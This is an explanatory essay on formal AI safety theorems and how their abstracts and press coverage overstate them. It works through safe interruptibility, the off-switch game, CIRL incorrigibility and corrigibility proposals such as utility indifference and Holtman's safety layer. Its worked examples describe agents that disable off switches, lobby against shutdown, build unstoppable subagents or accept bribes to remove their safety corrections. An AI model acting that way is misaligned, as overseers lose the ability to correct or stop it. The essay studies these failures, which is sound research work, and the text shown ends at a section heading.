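# What formal AI safety theorems prove and what their abstracts claim

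## How a theorem about an AI agent is built, and where a summary can go beyond it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of the work is experimental, and researchers train or test a system and report how it behaved. In the mathematical work, researchers formally describe an agent and its surroundings and pick a property that bears on safety, such as letting a person switch the agent off. They then prove that the agent has the property, or that no agent of that kind can have it.

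The *formal claim* of a theorem about an AI agent is the statement that the proof establishes, with all its definitions and assumptions. The *informal claim* is how a title, abstract, talk, press release or news story describes the result. The two can differ even when the mathematics is correct, and readers need some familiarity with the theorems to see where the difference begins.

### A robot that can wait

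The usual setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects numerical rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard textbook example of an office robot that searches for empty cans, waits for someone to bring it one, or goes back to recharge. A robot in a storeroom is a more useful example for questions of safety. It stands in front of a box, and its actions are to shelve the box, crush it, or wait for approval. The state records which box the robot is facing and whether the supervisor has approved. What happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and may involve chance.

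A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, for example "wait until the supervisor approves, then crush". To compare policies, theorists add up the rewards each one is expected to earn. Over an endless run that sum could be infinite, so they multiply a reward's value by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward in the model.

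So far the robot has been able to see everything it needs. If its camera cannot show whether the supervisor has signed the form, the process is *partially observable*, and the robot has to act on a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Murphy's example is a maze in which the same view of a door could belong to many places where the right move differs. An exact solution exists in principle whenever the rules of the environment are known, but Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable".

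### One proof and two abstracts

Now suppose the robot gets a reward of +1 each time it waits and −1 each time it shelves or crushes a box. If γ is strictly between 0 and 1, waiting is always possible, and the robot cannot change how the rewards are computed, then every optimal policy waits at every step.

The proof is short. No single reward exceeds 1, so no policy can collect more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A robot that always waits collects exactly this amount. A robot with any chance of acting at some step risks getting −1 there instead of +1, so its expected total falls below the maximum. With γ = 0.9 the maximum is 10, and crushing one box on the third step lowers the total by 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, to 8.38.

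This is a small safety theorem with the general form *if these assumptions hold, an agent of this kind has this property*. Here is a modest abstract for it.

At each step, a robot can shelve a box, crush it or wait. If it receives +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, can always wait, and cannot alter its rewards, then every optimal policy waits at every step, whether or not a supervisor has given approval. The result applies only to policies that are exactly optimal in this model, not to robots that learn their behaviour by training.

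The last two sentences are a *scope statement*, a description of which systems a result does and does not cover. Here is an inflated abstract of the same proof.

> Keeping autonomous AI under human control is an urgent problem. A simple reward scheme solves it by making the AI provably defer to human approval before it acts, however capable it is and whatever its environment.

The inflated version is hard to attack because most of it has some basis in the mathematics. The proof doesn't depend on how boxes arrive or how supervisors behave, so within the model the result holds in any environment. An optimal policy is also as capable as a policy can be, at least at collecting reward. A referee who checked the proof line by line would find no errors.

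### From the proof to the world

The proof is useful for a real storeroom only if the formal property matches the everyday meaning of its name, the modelled agent matches the trained one, the assumptions hold in deployment, and any numerical bound is small enough to matter.

"Defers to human approval" is the wrong description of the robot even inside the model. The supervisor appears in the state but not in the reward, so the robot waits before approval and keeps waiting after it. The *specification*, meaning the formal statement of the property a system should have, was "chooses *wait* at every step", which matches deference only until the supervisor approves. The same difficulty affects *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to be corrected or shut down by the people responsible for it. Different papers formalise it in different ways.

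Sometimes a careful reader can tell from the abstract that a theorem defines a word differently from ordinary usage. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They prove that the three are incompatible. A system that gives accurate instructions for making a poison could meet this definition of safety, while one that gets a single date wrong could not. Most people mean something very different by safety, but Panigrahy and Sharan restrict the claim in their abstract to "our formal definitions".

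Optimality matters in the step from the modelled agent to the trained one. Sutton and Barto treat the optimal policy as an ideal that real agents can only approximate, and say that learning one "rarely happens" in practice. Solving for one exactly requires accurate knowledge of how the environment works, enough computing power, and states that contain everything relevant about the past, and they say these assumptions rarely hold. Backgammon fails only the computing requirement. It has about 10²⁰ positions, and they estimated that solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

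A robot can be nearly optimal without nearly always waiting. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits fifty times and then crushes boxes for ever still collects about 9.9 of the possible 10, because discounting means that rewards after the fiftieth step add almost nothing to the total. A training process that brought the robot to within about one per cent of the best score could produce this policy. How far theorems about optimal policies apply to trained systems is also central to a long dispute over power-seeking.

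A *modelling assumption* is a condition that must hold of a real system before the theorem applies to it. In the storeroom, one such assumption is that the robot cannot alter its own rewards. Sutton and Barto build this into the framework by always treating the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task. This convention is reasonable in a textbook, but the theorem does not apply to a real robot with access to the computer that calculates its rewards.

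Assumptions can also carry nearly all the weight of a result, and Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, offers an unusually open example. The proposal is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down, and to place it in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off button just outside. Any AI strong enough to be dangerous would then escape and switch itself off. Conitzer's informal theorem is that nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities, provided that:

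- every dangerous set of capabilities lies above some weaker set that already suffices to escape the enclosure;
- developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger;
- that AI does in fact escape and press the button at once;
- people then stop building stronger systems.

Given these assumptions, the proof takes one sentence. The last assumption is about people rather than machines, and mathematics can't guarantee it. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says the exercise is meant to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be, not to convince anyone that all will be well. Stated without its assumptions, the theorem would sound extremely reassuring.

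Finally, the size of the bound matters. Many theorems bound a probability instead of giving a flat yes or no, and such a guarantee can be true and still exclude nothing. In the storeroom example, suppose γ is 0.9 again and the robot's expected total falls short of 10 by at most 0.1. Acting on step *k* lowers the total by 2 × 0.9^(*k*−1), so later actions lower it less, and the probability that the robot acts at least once in the first *n* steps is at most 0.05/0.9^(*n*−1). This limit is 5 per cent for one step and about 13 per cent for ten. For thirty steps it is 1.06, which is a *vacuous bound* because every probability is at most 1.

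*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies a system trained to estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no reward for the effects its answers have on the world. A filter withholds answers that the system rates as too likely to cause harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this filter, it would cause a given harm with a probability above a set threshold. The central theorem shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others, and *C* is the factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a million, the bound would be one in a thousand with a *C* of a thousand, and 1 with a *C* of a million.

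Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but they did not measure either. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, which a random predictor is very unlikely to make, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. These arguments are reasonable, and the safety of any actual system would depend on them much more than on the algebra. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the abstract, which refers to "assumptions on the training dynamics" and to the "argued sparsity" of dangerous predictors. In the introduction, they also exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, and deployments in which several predictors interact from what the paper establishes.

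### Wrong proofs and broad descriptions

In the cases discussed below, the common problem is a true theorem that someone describes too broadly. Errors in the proofs are rare, and none of these gaps is one. Checking a proof can find a line that does not follow from the lines before it, but it cannot find an overly broad description. For example, proof-checking software would accept the storeroom argument under either abstract, because the abstract is not part of its input.

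This habit also occurs outside safety research. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims and leaves room for slippage between them. In one form, a theorem lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claims, and Steinhardt cites one of his own papers as an example. In another, researchers appeal loosely to a famous result. They often invoke the "no free lunch" theorem to justify using methods without guarantees, although the theorem does not rule out methods that have them.

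### Why prove theorems about simplified agents

Although much can go wrong between a proof and its summary, proofs are still useful to safety researchers, mainly because whoever writes a proof has to write the assumptions down. Conitzer expects a proof to need strong assumptions and adds that "making those explicit should be instructive". Even in the storeroom example, someone who merely felt that a robot paid to wait would be safe might never have thought about who controls the reward computer, or noticed that the robot ignores approval when it comes.

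A second argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. Tests show only how a system behaved under the test conditions, while a theorem covers every system that satisfies its premises, including those too new or too dangerous to test by trial and error. The theorem's practical value depends on whether people have better reasons to believe its premises than they already had to believe the system was safe. The premises do not have to be exactly true, since a proof based on approximate physics can still be good evidence about a real machine.

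Critics object that for large learned models the premises are too far from reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about starting conditions. *Formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification, therefore can't cover the parts of the world that we can't model precisely. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. And if the proof relies on a *world model*, a formal description of the environment, someone still has to show that the description fits the real environment closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds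 would rather see that effort go directly into working out what could go wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in the field's portfolio, and he maintains a widely used tool for testing software against stated properties. His complaint is about papers that "substantially over-claim", so there is less disagreement than the talk's title suggests. Both sides accept that a theorem is only as good as its assumptions. They disagree about how often anyone will manage to state assumptions that are both true of a large learned model and strong enough to prove something from, and so far the sceptics have the better argument. Their objection counts against particular uses of theorems, but not against using proofs to expose assumptions. This also makes inflated abstracts look worse, because if the main benefit of a proof is that it exposes assumptions, a summary that omits them loses that benefit.

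The cases below include proofs about off switches, corrigibility, *impact measures* (penalties meant to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires), and neural networks small enough to verify. The same questions apply to each case. What does the model include and leave out? What do the authors assume, and what exactly do they prove? What did they, or the people who reported their work, claim the proof shows? Where the claim went further than the proof, who corrected it?

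## Two early off-switch theorems, the "kill switch" headlines and "provably beneficial" AI

An operator who can switch off an AI system can stop it when it makes a mistake nobody foresaw. But a system trained to collect reward may learn to resist being switched off, because it collects no reward while it is off. In 2016 two groups released theorems about this problem. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute studied what an agent learns when people keep interrupting it. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked when an agent would choose not to disable its off switch.

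### How interruptions can teach the wrong lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The outdoor job's reward is therefore at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Because shutdowns reduce its reward, a robot that could reach its own off switch might also learn to disable it.

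Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An *interruption scheme* has three parts. A rule, *I*, determines when to interrupt the agent, such as when an operator sends a signal. A substitute policy determines what the agent does during the interruption, such as stop moving. A number θ, between 0 and 1, caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. At each step the agent follows the substitute policy with probability θ × *I*, and otherwise follows its own policy. Orseau explained in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) that the supervisor can take control and make the agent believe that it "chooses" to shut down.

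An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every such rule and every substitute policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 lets the agent's own policy become optimal for the original task. Here, optimality concerns what would happen if the interruptions stopped for good after the agent had run for some time. The gap between the discounted reward the agent could expect from then on and the most that any policy could expect from the same position must shrink to zero as that running time grows. A weaker version of the definition requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero.

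Whether a learning algorithm passes depends on how it values the next state when it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of the estimated discounted future reward for each action in each state. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the value of the next state. For that value, Q-learning uses its estimate for the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses its estimate for the action the agent actually performs there, even if an operator forced it.

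One of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs uses an agent that can earn 0.9 at every step by staying put. It can earn 1 at every step by moving elsewhere, but an operator there sometimes forces it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. Suppose the agent moves, earns 1, and is then under the operator's control. If its table lists the best action there at 2 and the forced action at 1, Q-learning moves its estimate for moving towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With frequent interruptions, Sarsa's estimate settles below 1.8, so the agent learns to avoid the operator.

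Q-learning therefore meets the definition as it stands, but Sarsa does not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update, replacing the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

### What the proof leaves open

The Q-learning theorem assumes a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always stopped the agent in some state would prevent it from trying every action there, so θ has to start below 1.

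Because θ is part of the agent, a value below 1 means that the agent sometimes ignores the button when somebody presses it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong propose is θ = 1 − *c*′/log *t* at step *t*, where *c*′ is at most 1. With *c*′ = 1, the agent would still ignore the button about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller *c*′ makes the agent obey the button more often but leaves it less room to explore. The theorem gives no limit on how many steps the agent needs before its behaviour is close to optimal.

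Orseau and Armstrong write that safe interruptibility could help people take control of a robot whose misbehaviour may have irreversible consequences, but their Q-learning model requires that the agent can always get back to where it was, so nothing in it is irreversible. They partly address this with a theorem about an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, including environments with unrecoverable mistakes. However, no computer could run that agent, and it meets only the weaker, averaged definition.

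They also assume that the designers have written a correct reward function for the task, and they say so in the introduction. Many people who worry about off switches are worried about cases where the reward function is wrong.

The most important gap is in the definition itself. Safe interruptibility removes only one reason for disabling the button, which is that the agent loses reward when it is interrupted. Suppose the warehouse robot earns reward for clearing the floor, and the receiver for the stop signal stands on the floor. In a world without interruptions, the best policy clears the receiver away, so a safely interruptible robot will learn to do that too. The definition also compares only rewards, so a policy that disables the button without losing reward can satisfy it, even if disabling the button earns the robot nothing.

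In their abstract, Orseau and Armstrong say they explore "a way to make sure a learning agent will not learn to prevent" interruptions. This is fair if it means only that interruptions will not teach the agent to resist, rather than that the agent will not resist at all. The abstract is fairly careful in other respects. They name the algorithms and call the idealised agent uncomputable, though they omit the assumptions of a correct reward function and endless learning. In the introduction, they go further and respond to the worry that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down. They offer their idealised agent as a counterexample that "thus will not try to prevent" an operator from interrupting it. That does not follow from the theorem, because the best policy for some tasks may include disabling the button.

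### The headlines

Armstrong was also an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which introduced the work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a paper on "error-tolerant agent designs". Press coverage was less restrained. TIME's headline was *Google Is Building a Big Red Button to Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, and the line beneath it said Elon Musk "doesn't need to be worried anymore". TechRadar's headline, which began *Don't panic*, announced a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, and the article said it would let people turn off "super intelligent systems". Newsweek wrote that the methods "could one day save the world" and mentioned none of the assumptions.

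The paper contains only definitions and proofs, which assume that a working button exists. Google had not built one. "Kill switch" is also a misleading name, because Orseau and Armstrong studied an agent that people stop, redirect and then allow to carry on. Only an agent that carries on can learn a bad lesson from being stopped. The theorems cover two algorithms that fill in tables and one agent that could never be run, rather than any superintelligent system that could be built.

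Some of the coverage included caveats. Business Insider India's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) named both algorithms and quoted Orseau and Armstrong's admission that it is "unclear if all algorithms can be easily made safely interruptible". The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quoted the abstract accurately below its headline. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* warned that the method "would only work in very specific scenarios". Its reason was that a superintelligent machine could read the study and remove the interruption policy. That worry is sensible but has little to do with the proofs' assumptions, and a reader would still not have learned that the designers must get the reward function right.

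Orseau and Armstrong bear a little of the responsibility for the "kill switch" headlines, since their abstract uses the phrase "big red button" and they brought up superintelligence themselves. Still, Yudkowsky gave a short and accurate description in *Interruptibility*, where he wrote that if people interrupt an agent, "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions". He called this a subproblem of corrigibility, for which he and three colleagues had drawn up a longer list of conditions in 2015.

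### A robot that is unsure what people want

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that an AI might become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. He thinks this danger, which Orseau and Armstrong set aside, is the main one. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, therefore studied a robot that is trying to help a person but does not know exactly what she wants.

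The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- wait, and let her either allow the action or switch the robot off.

If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields whichever of *U* and 0 is larger. In expectation this is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without her, the robot can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0), the larger of what it expects from acting and what it gets from switching off. The advantage of waiting is therefore

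Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Δ is never negative because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. If the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, Δ is strictly positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, with the person's choice as the information.

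Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 9, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore prefers to wait, even though it is 90 per cent sure the action is good.

Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, whatever the stakes. She allows the good action with probability 1 − *p*, which adds 9(1 − *p*), and allows the bad one with probability *p*, which subtracts 2*p*. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 11*p*, and the robot does better by going ahead without her once *p* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. If the robot is more confident and puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1 per cent, waiting is better only if her error rate is below about 2 per cent. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human.

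Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss human error at length. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the numbers above, the robot would then stop waiting once she wrongly blocked about 21 per cent of good actions and wrongly allowed about 6 per cent of bad ones. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the exact formula

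Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how quickly she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or the person has better judgement, and less reason when it has a strong prior opinion.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. They described the original's bell curve and error model as typically unrealistic, but kept the rest of the game unchanged.

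The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* concludes that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives "leads to safer designs". The algebra shows this for a one-off decision inside the model. The word "appropriate" reflects Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' finding that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state a limitation in their conclusion that is missing from the abstract. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn *U* in some other way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the example above, where the person errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 8.45, while disabling the switch and learning *U* without losing any utility is worth 9. This is a serious restriction because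 real systems have many ways to learn about people. They also left the study of errors in the robot's model to future work.

### A robot with a mistake in its model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines those errors. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader framework in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about those goals start out correct, and Carey dropped that assumption.

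In Carey's main example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and believes the action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it considers both values better than shutting down. An order to shut down can only change how likely it thinks each value is, so it takes the action anyway.

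In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful. The human loses 2.5 on average from these cases and can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive expected result.

Carey then tried some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey every shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid receiving the order, it does so, and the benefit disappears. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly built robot shut down for no reason. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, because the robot will avoid the button for even a slight gain.

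Carey accepts the original proof and says it applies if the designers have made no errors in the robot's prior beliefs or its model of human reward. Carey objects that people most need a shutdown button when the designers have made such an error, and concludes that unless designers can be extremely precise, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey prefers a small shutdown module with verified code that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong.

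Carey's example shows that a robot's uncertainty about human goals protects people only against mistakes the robot has already considered. This seems to me the most damaging objection to using the theorem as a safety argument. Carey invented the one-in-ten error rate, so the example cannot show how often real systems would fail in this way.

Even a robot with a correct model may not be able to learn a person's goal with certainty from her behaviour. A lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if every action that is optimal for her real goal is also optimal for some other goal, seeing her take one of those actions cannot make the robot certain of her real goal, even if she never makes mistakes. For example, suppose the two goals start out equally likely, the real one has a single best action, and the other has that action and one more. If people are equally likely to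 choose any of their best actions, seeing the shared one raises the robot's confidence in the real goal only to two-thirds.

### A robot that knows something the human does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. This assumption is odd because people worry about switching off machines mainly when the machines are very capable. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* but kept the human perfectly rational.

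Their main example is an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type, and she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
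| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 she expects an average of −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects 2 and agrees, so the overall expected value is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, so even a perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user sometimes runs code without asking her.

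The original theorem still holds as a special case. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, even when neither knows the full situation. Always waiting is also optimal if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, an assistant that could report the type of code could always wait, and the result would be worth 2.

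Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best arrangement has the assistant run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Allowing the AI one extra message can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which it turns an AI that always waits into one that almost never does.

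Garber and colleagues write in their abstract that AI agents in the model "sometimes avoid shutdown". In the file example, this means running a script without asking, in a way that serves the user better on average. The wording is correct under their definitions, but it sounds more alarming than the example, and an informal claim can exaggerate danger as easily as safety. They address this in their discussion, arguing that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about, so a policy that maximises it can still be undesirable. They also leave open whether situations like their examples often arise in practice.

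### What "provably beneficial" promises

Russell co-wrote both *The Off-Switch Game* and the partially observable version. He calls the kind of AI that this research is meant to produce "provably beneficial", and he used the phrase as a chapter title in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Someone who sees the phrase but hasn't read the papers could easily think that a proof already exists and covers real machines.

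The papers he has co-written are much more guarded. *The Off-Switch Game* calls human rationality a "strong assumption" that is untenable in many situations. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, list four assumptions that they keep: the human is rational, she and the AI share the same payoffs, the game lasts one round, and asking her does not lower the payoff. They "expect these assumptions to sometimes fail in practice". The last one matters in the earlier example, where waiting for a perfect human was worth 9 and acting was worth 7. If the time and attention she spends on each question lower the payoff by more than 2, the robot stops asking.

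"Provably" holds only under the listed assumptions, and "beneficial" means only that the AI maximises a payoff function, which Garber and colleagues say may leave out part of what people want. "Provably beneficial" is a reasonable name for a research goal, but it overstates the off-switch results. Some of the best evidence for that comes from a paper Russell co-wrote.

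## What "corrigible" means in the proofs, and a dispute over one abstract

The two off-switch theorems each deal with one reason an agent might resist being stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already asked for much more. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts many forms of outside correction, and they list four things this must include:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
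- it does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault;
- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

They present the list as a minimum, so an agent could do all four and still not deserve the name. They then turned to a smaller problem that they could write down mathematically. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It chooses whatever gives the highest expected score on a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The programmers have one function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

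1. shuts down if the button is pressed;
2. has no incentive to prevent the press;
3. has no incentive to cause it;
4. builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise does its normal work.

The formal list is already narrower than the informal one. It leaves out repairs, and it covers deception only where deception affects the button.

### Paying an agent not to care

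The obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the agent will give up something of value to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent may deliberately cause harm so that they press it.

Armstrong's *utility indifference* technique replaces the fixed reward with one that changes when the programmers press the button. The agent then receives a correction equal to what it expected from normal work minus what it expected from shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2. The correction is 8, so the agent gets 10 either way and will not give up any reward to influence the button.

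Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when told to, but will not give up even a trivial amount of utility to make its creations shut down too. In their example, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers the utility of normal work by 0.1, and that a shutdown with the machines still running has a utility of −1,000. If the agent makes them obey, normal work is worth 9.9, and the correction raises shutdown to 9.9 as well. If it does not, normal work is worth 10, and the correction grows to 1,010, which raises shutdown to 10. The agent therefore builds machines that nobody can stop, however bad the result.

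In the second failure, an agent gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the agent's own button on tails. The correction is based on what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values the arm at 10 and builds it. In a more serious setting, an agent like this might arrange its own shutdown in all but the luckiest outcomes.

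The informal claim in Soares and colleagues' abstract matches their formal one. They report that none of the proposals met all the requirements, and call the problem "wide-open". They add that they do not expect anyone to use these methods to attach real shutdown buttons.

### Holtman's safety layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tried to solve the corrigibility problem. The running example is an agent that manages a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, and from then on each petrol car is worth -2 to the agent. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

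Without Holtman's safety layer, the simulated agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. If each lobbying action delays the press by two steps, the button is never pressed during the factory's 25-step life. The layer adds a correction to the agent's utility when the button is pressed, much like the one Soares and colleagues examined. With the layer, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the press and switches to electric cars, even when lobbying would be very effective.

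In the 2015 model, nothing could alter the agent's utility function. Holtman's main change is to put the reward function inside the simulated universe, where the agent or something else can change it. The agent then has a reason to protect that function, including the part that governs shutdown, because a successor with different rewards would do worse by the agent's present standards. Holtman argues that the earlier negative result came partly from leaving this out.

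The agent still neglected equipment that it would need only after the button press. In one run, a fault was going to disable electric-car production at step 10, and the agent would not give up a single petrol car to prevent it. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for letting the expected success of shutdown fall below a minimum, and added a sixth property to the original five, requiring the agent to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs to shut down successfully.

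Holtman writes in the introduction that the agents satisfy all six properties. The proofs cover less than that, and they need three constraints:

- in every situation, the agent picks an action that leaves its reward function unchanged;
- the rewards do not depend on which reward function is installed;
- nothing else in the universe reacts to which one is installed.

Given these, Holtman proves the first and fifth properties. After the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one built only to shut down. Before then, it acts exactly like a normal agent with the new penalty.

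The second and third properties, about not preventing or causing the press, depend on designers making the button hard to tamper with, because the simulated agent presses or disables it once doing so raises output by one per cent. For the fourth, Holtman mostly assumes that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can stop, since the agents' own plans may change. The shutdown rewards count only finished petrol cars, so they don't discourage building an unstoppable subagent that makes petrol engines. The sixth property holds if nothing in the universe works against it. Holtman also assumes throughout that the agent's sensors report correctly.

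Holtman goes through the properties one at a time and states what each depends on. In the 2020 version, Holtman adds that an agent satisfying all six may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". Holtman could not finish the proof without assuming the third constraint, and so asked what an agent might do in a universe where it failed. The agent turned out to have an incentive to build a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it ever detected a pure shutdown agent. The device would help the agent even if it never went off, because its existence lowers the figure that the correction subtracts. Holtman then designed a version of the layer that removes the incentive.

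Holtman condenses the constraints into one phrase in the abstract, writing that the layer provably "works as intended in a large set of non-hostile universes". Two animals illustrate hostile universes. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its rewards, which no design could survive. The Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars for removing its own correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying again. A further penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but also makes the agent easier to blackmail and may lead it to devote a lot of resources to guarding against meteorites.

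The Cat shows that a good enough offer to the agent is enough to make a universe count as hostile, and such offers are common in the real world. Holtman's abstract leaves this out, saying that hostile universes "may contain forces strong enough to break safety features", which suggests an attack.

### The 2021 exchange

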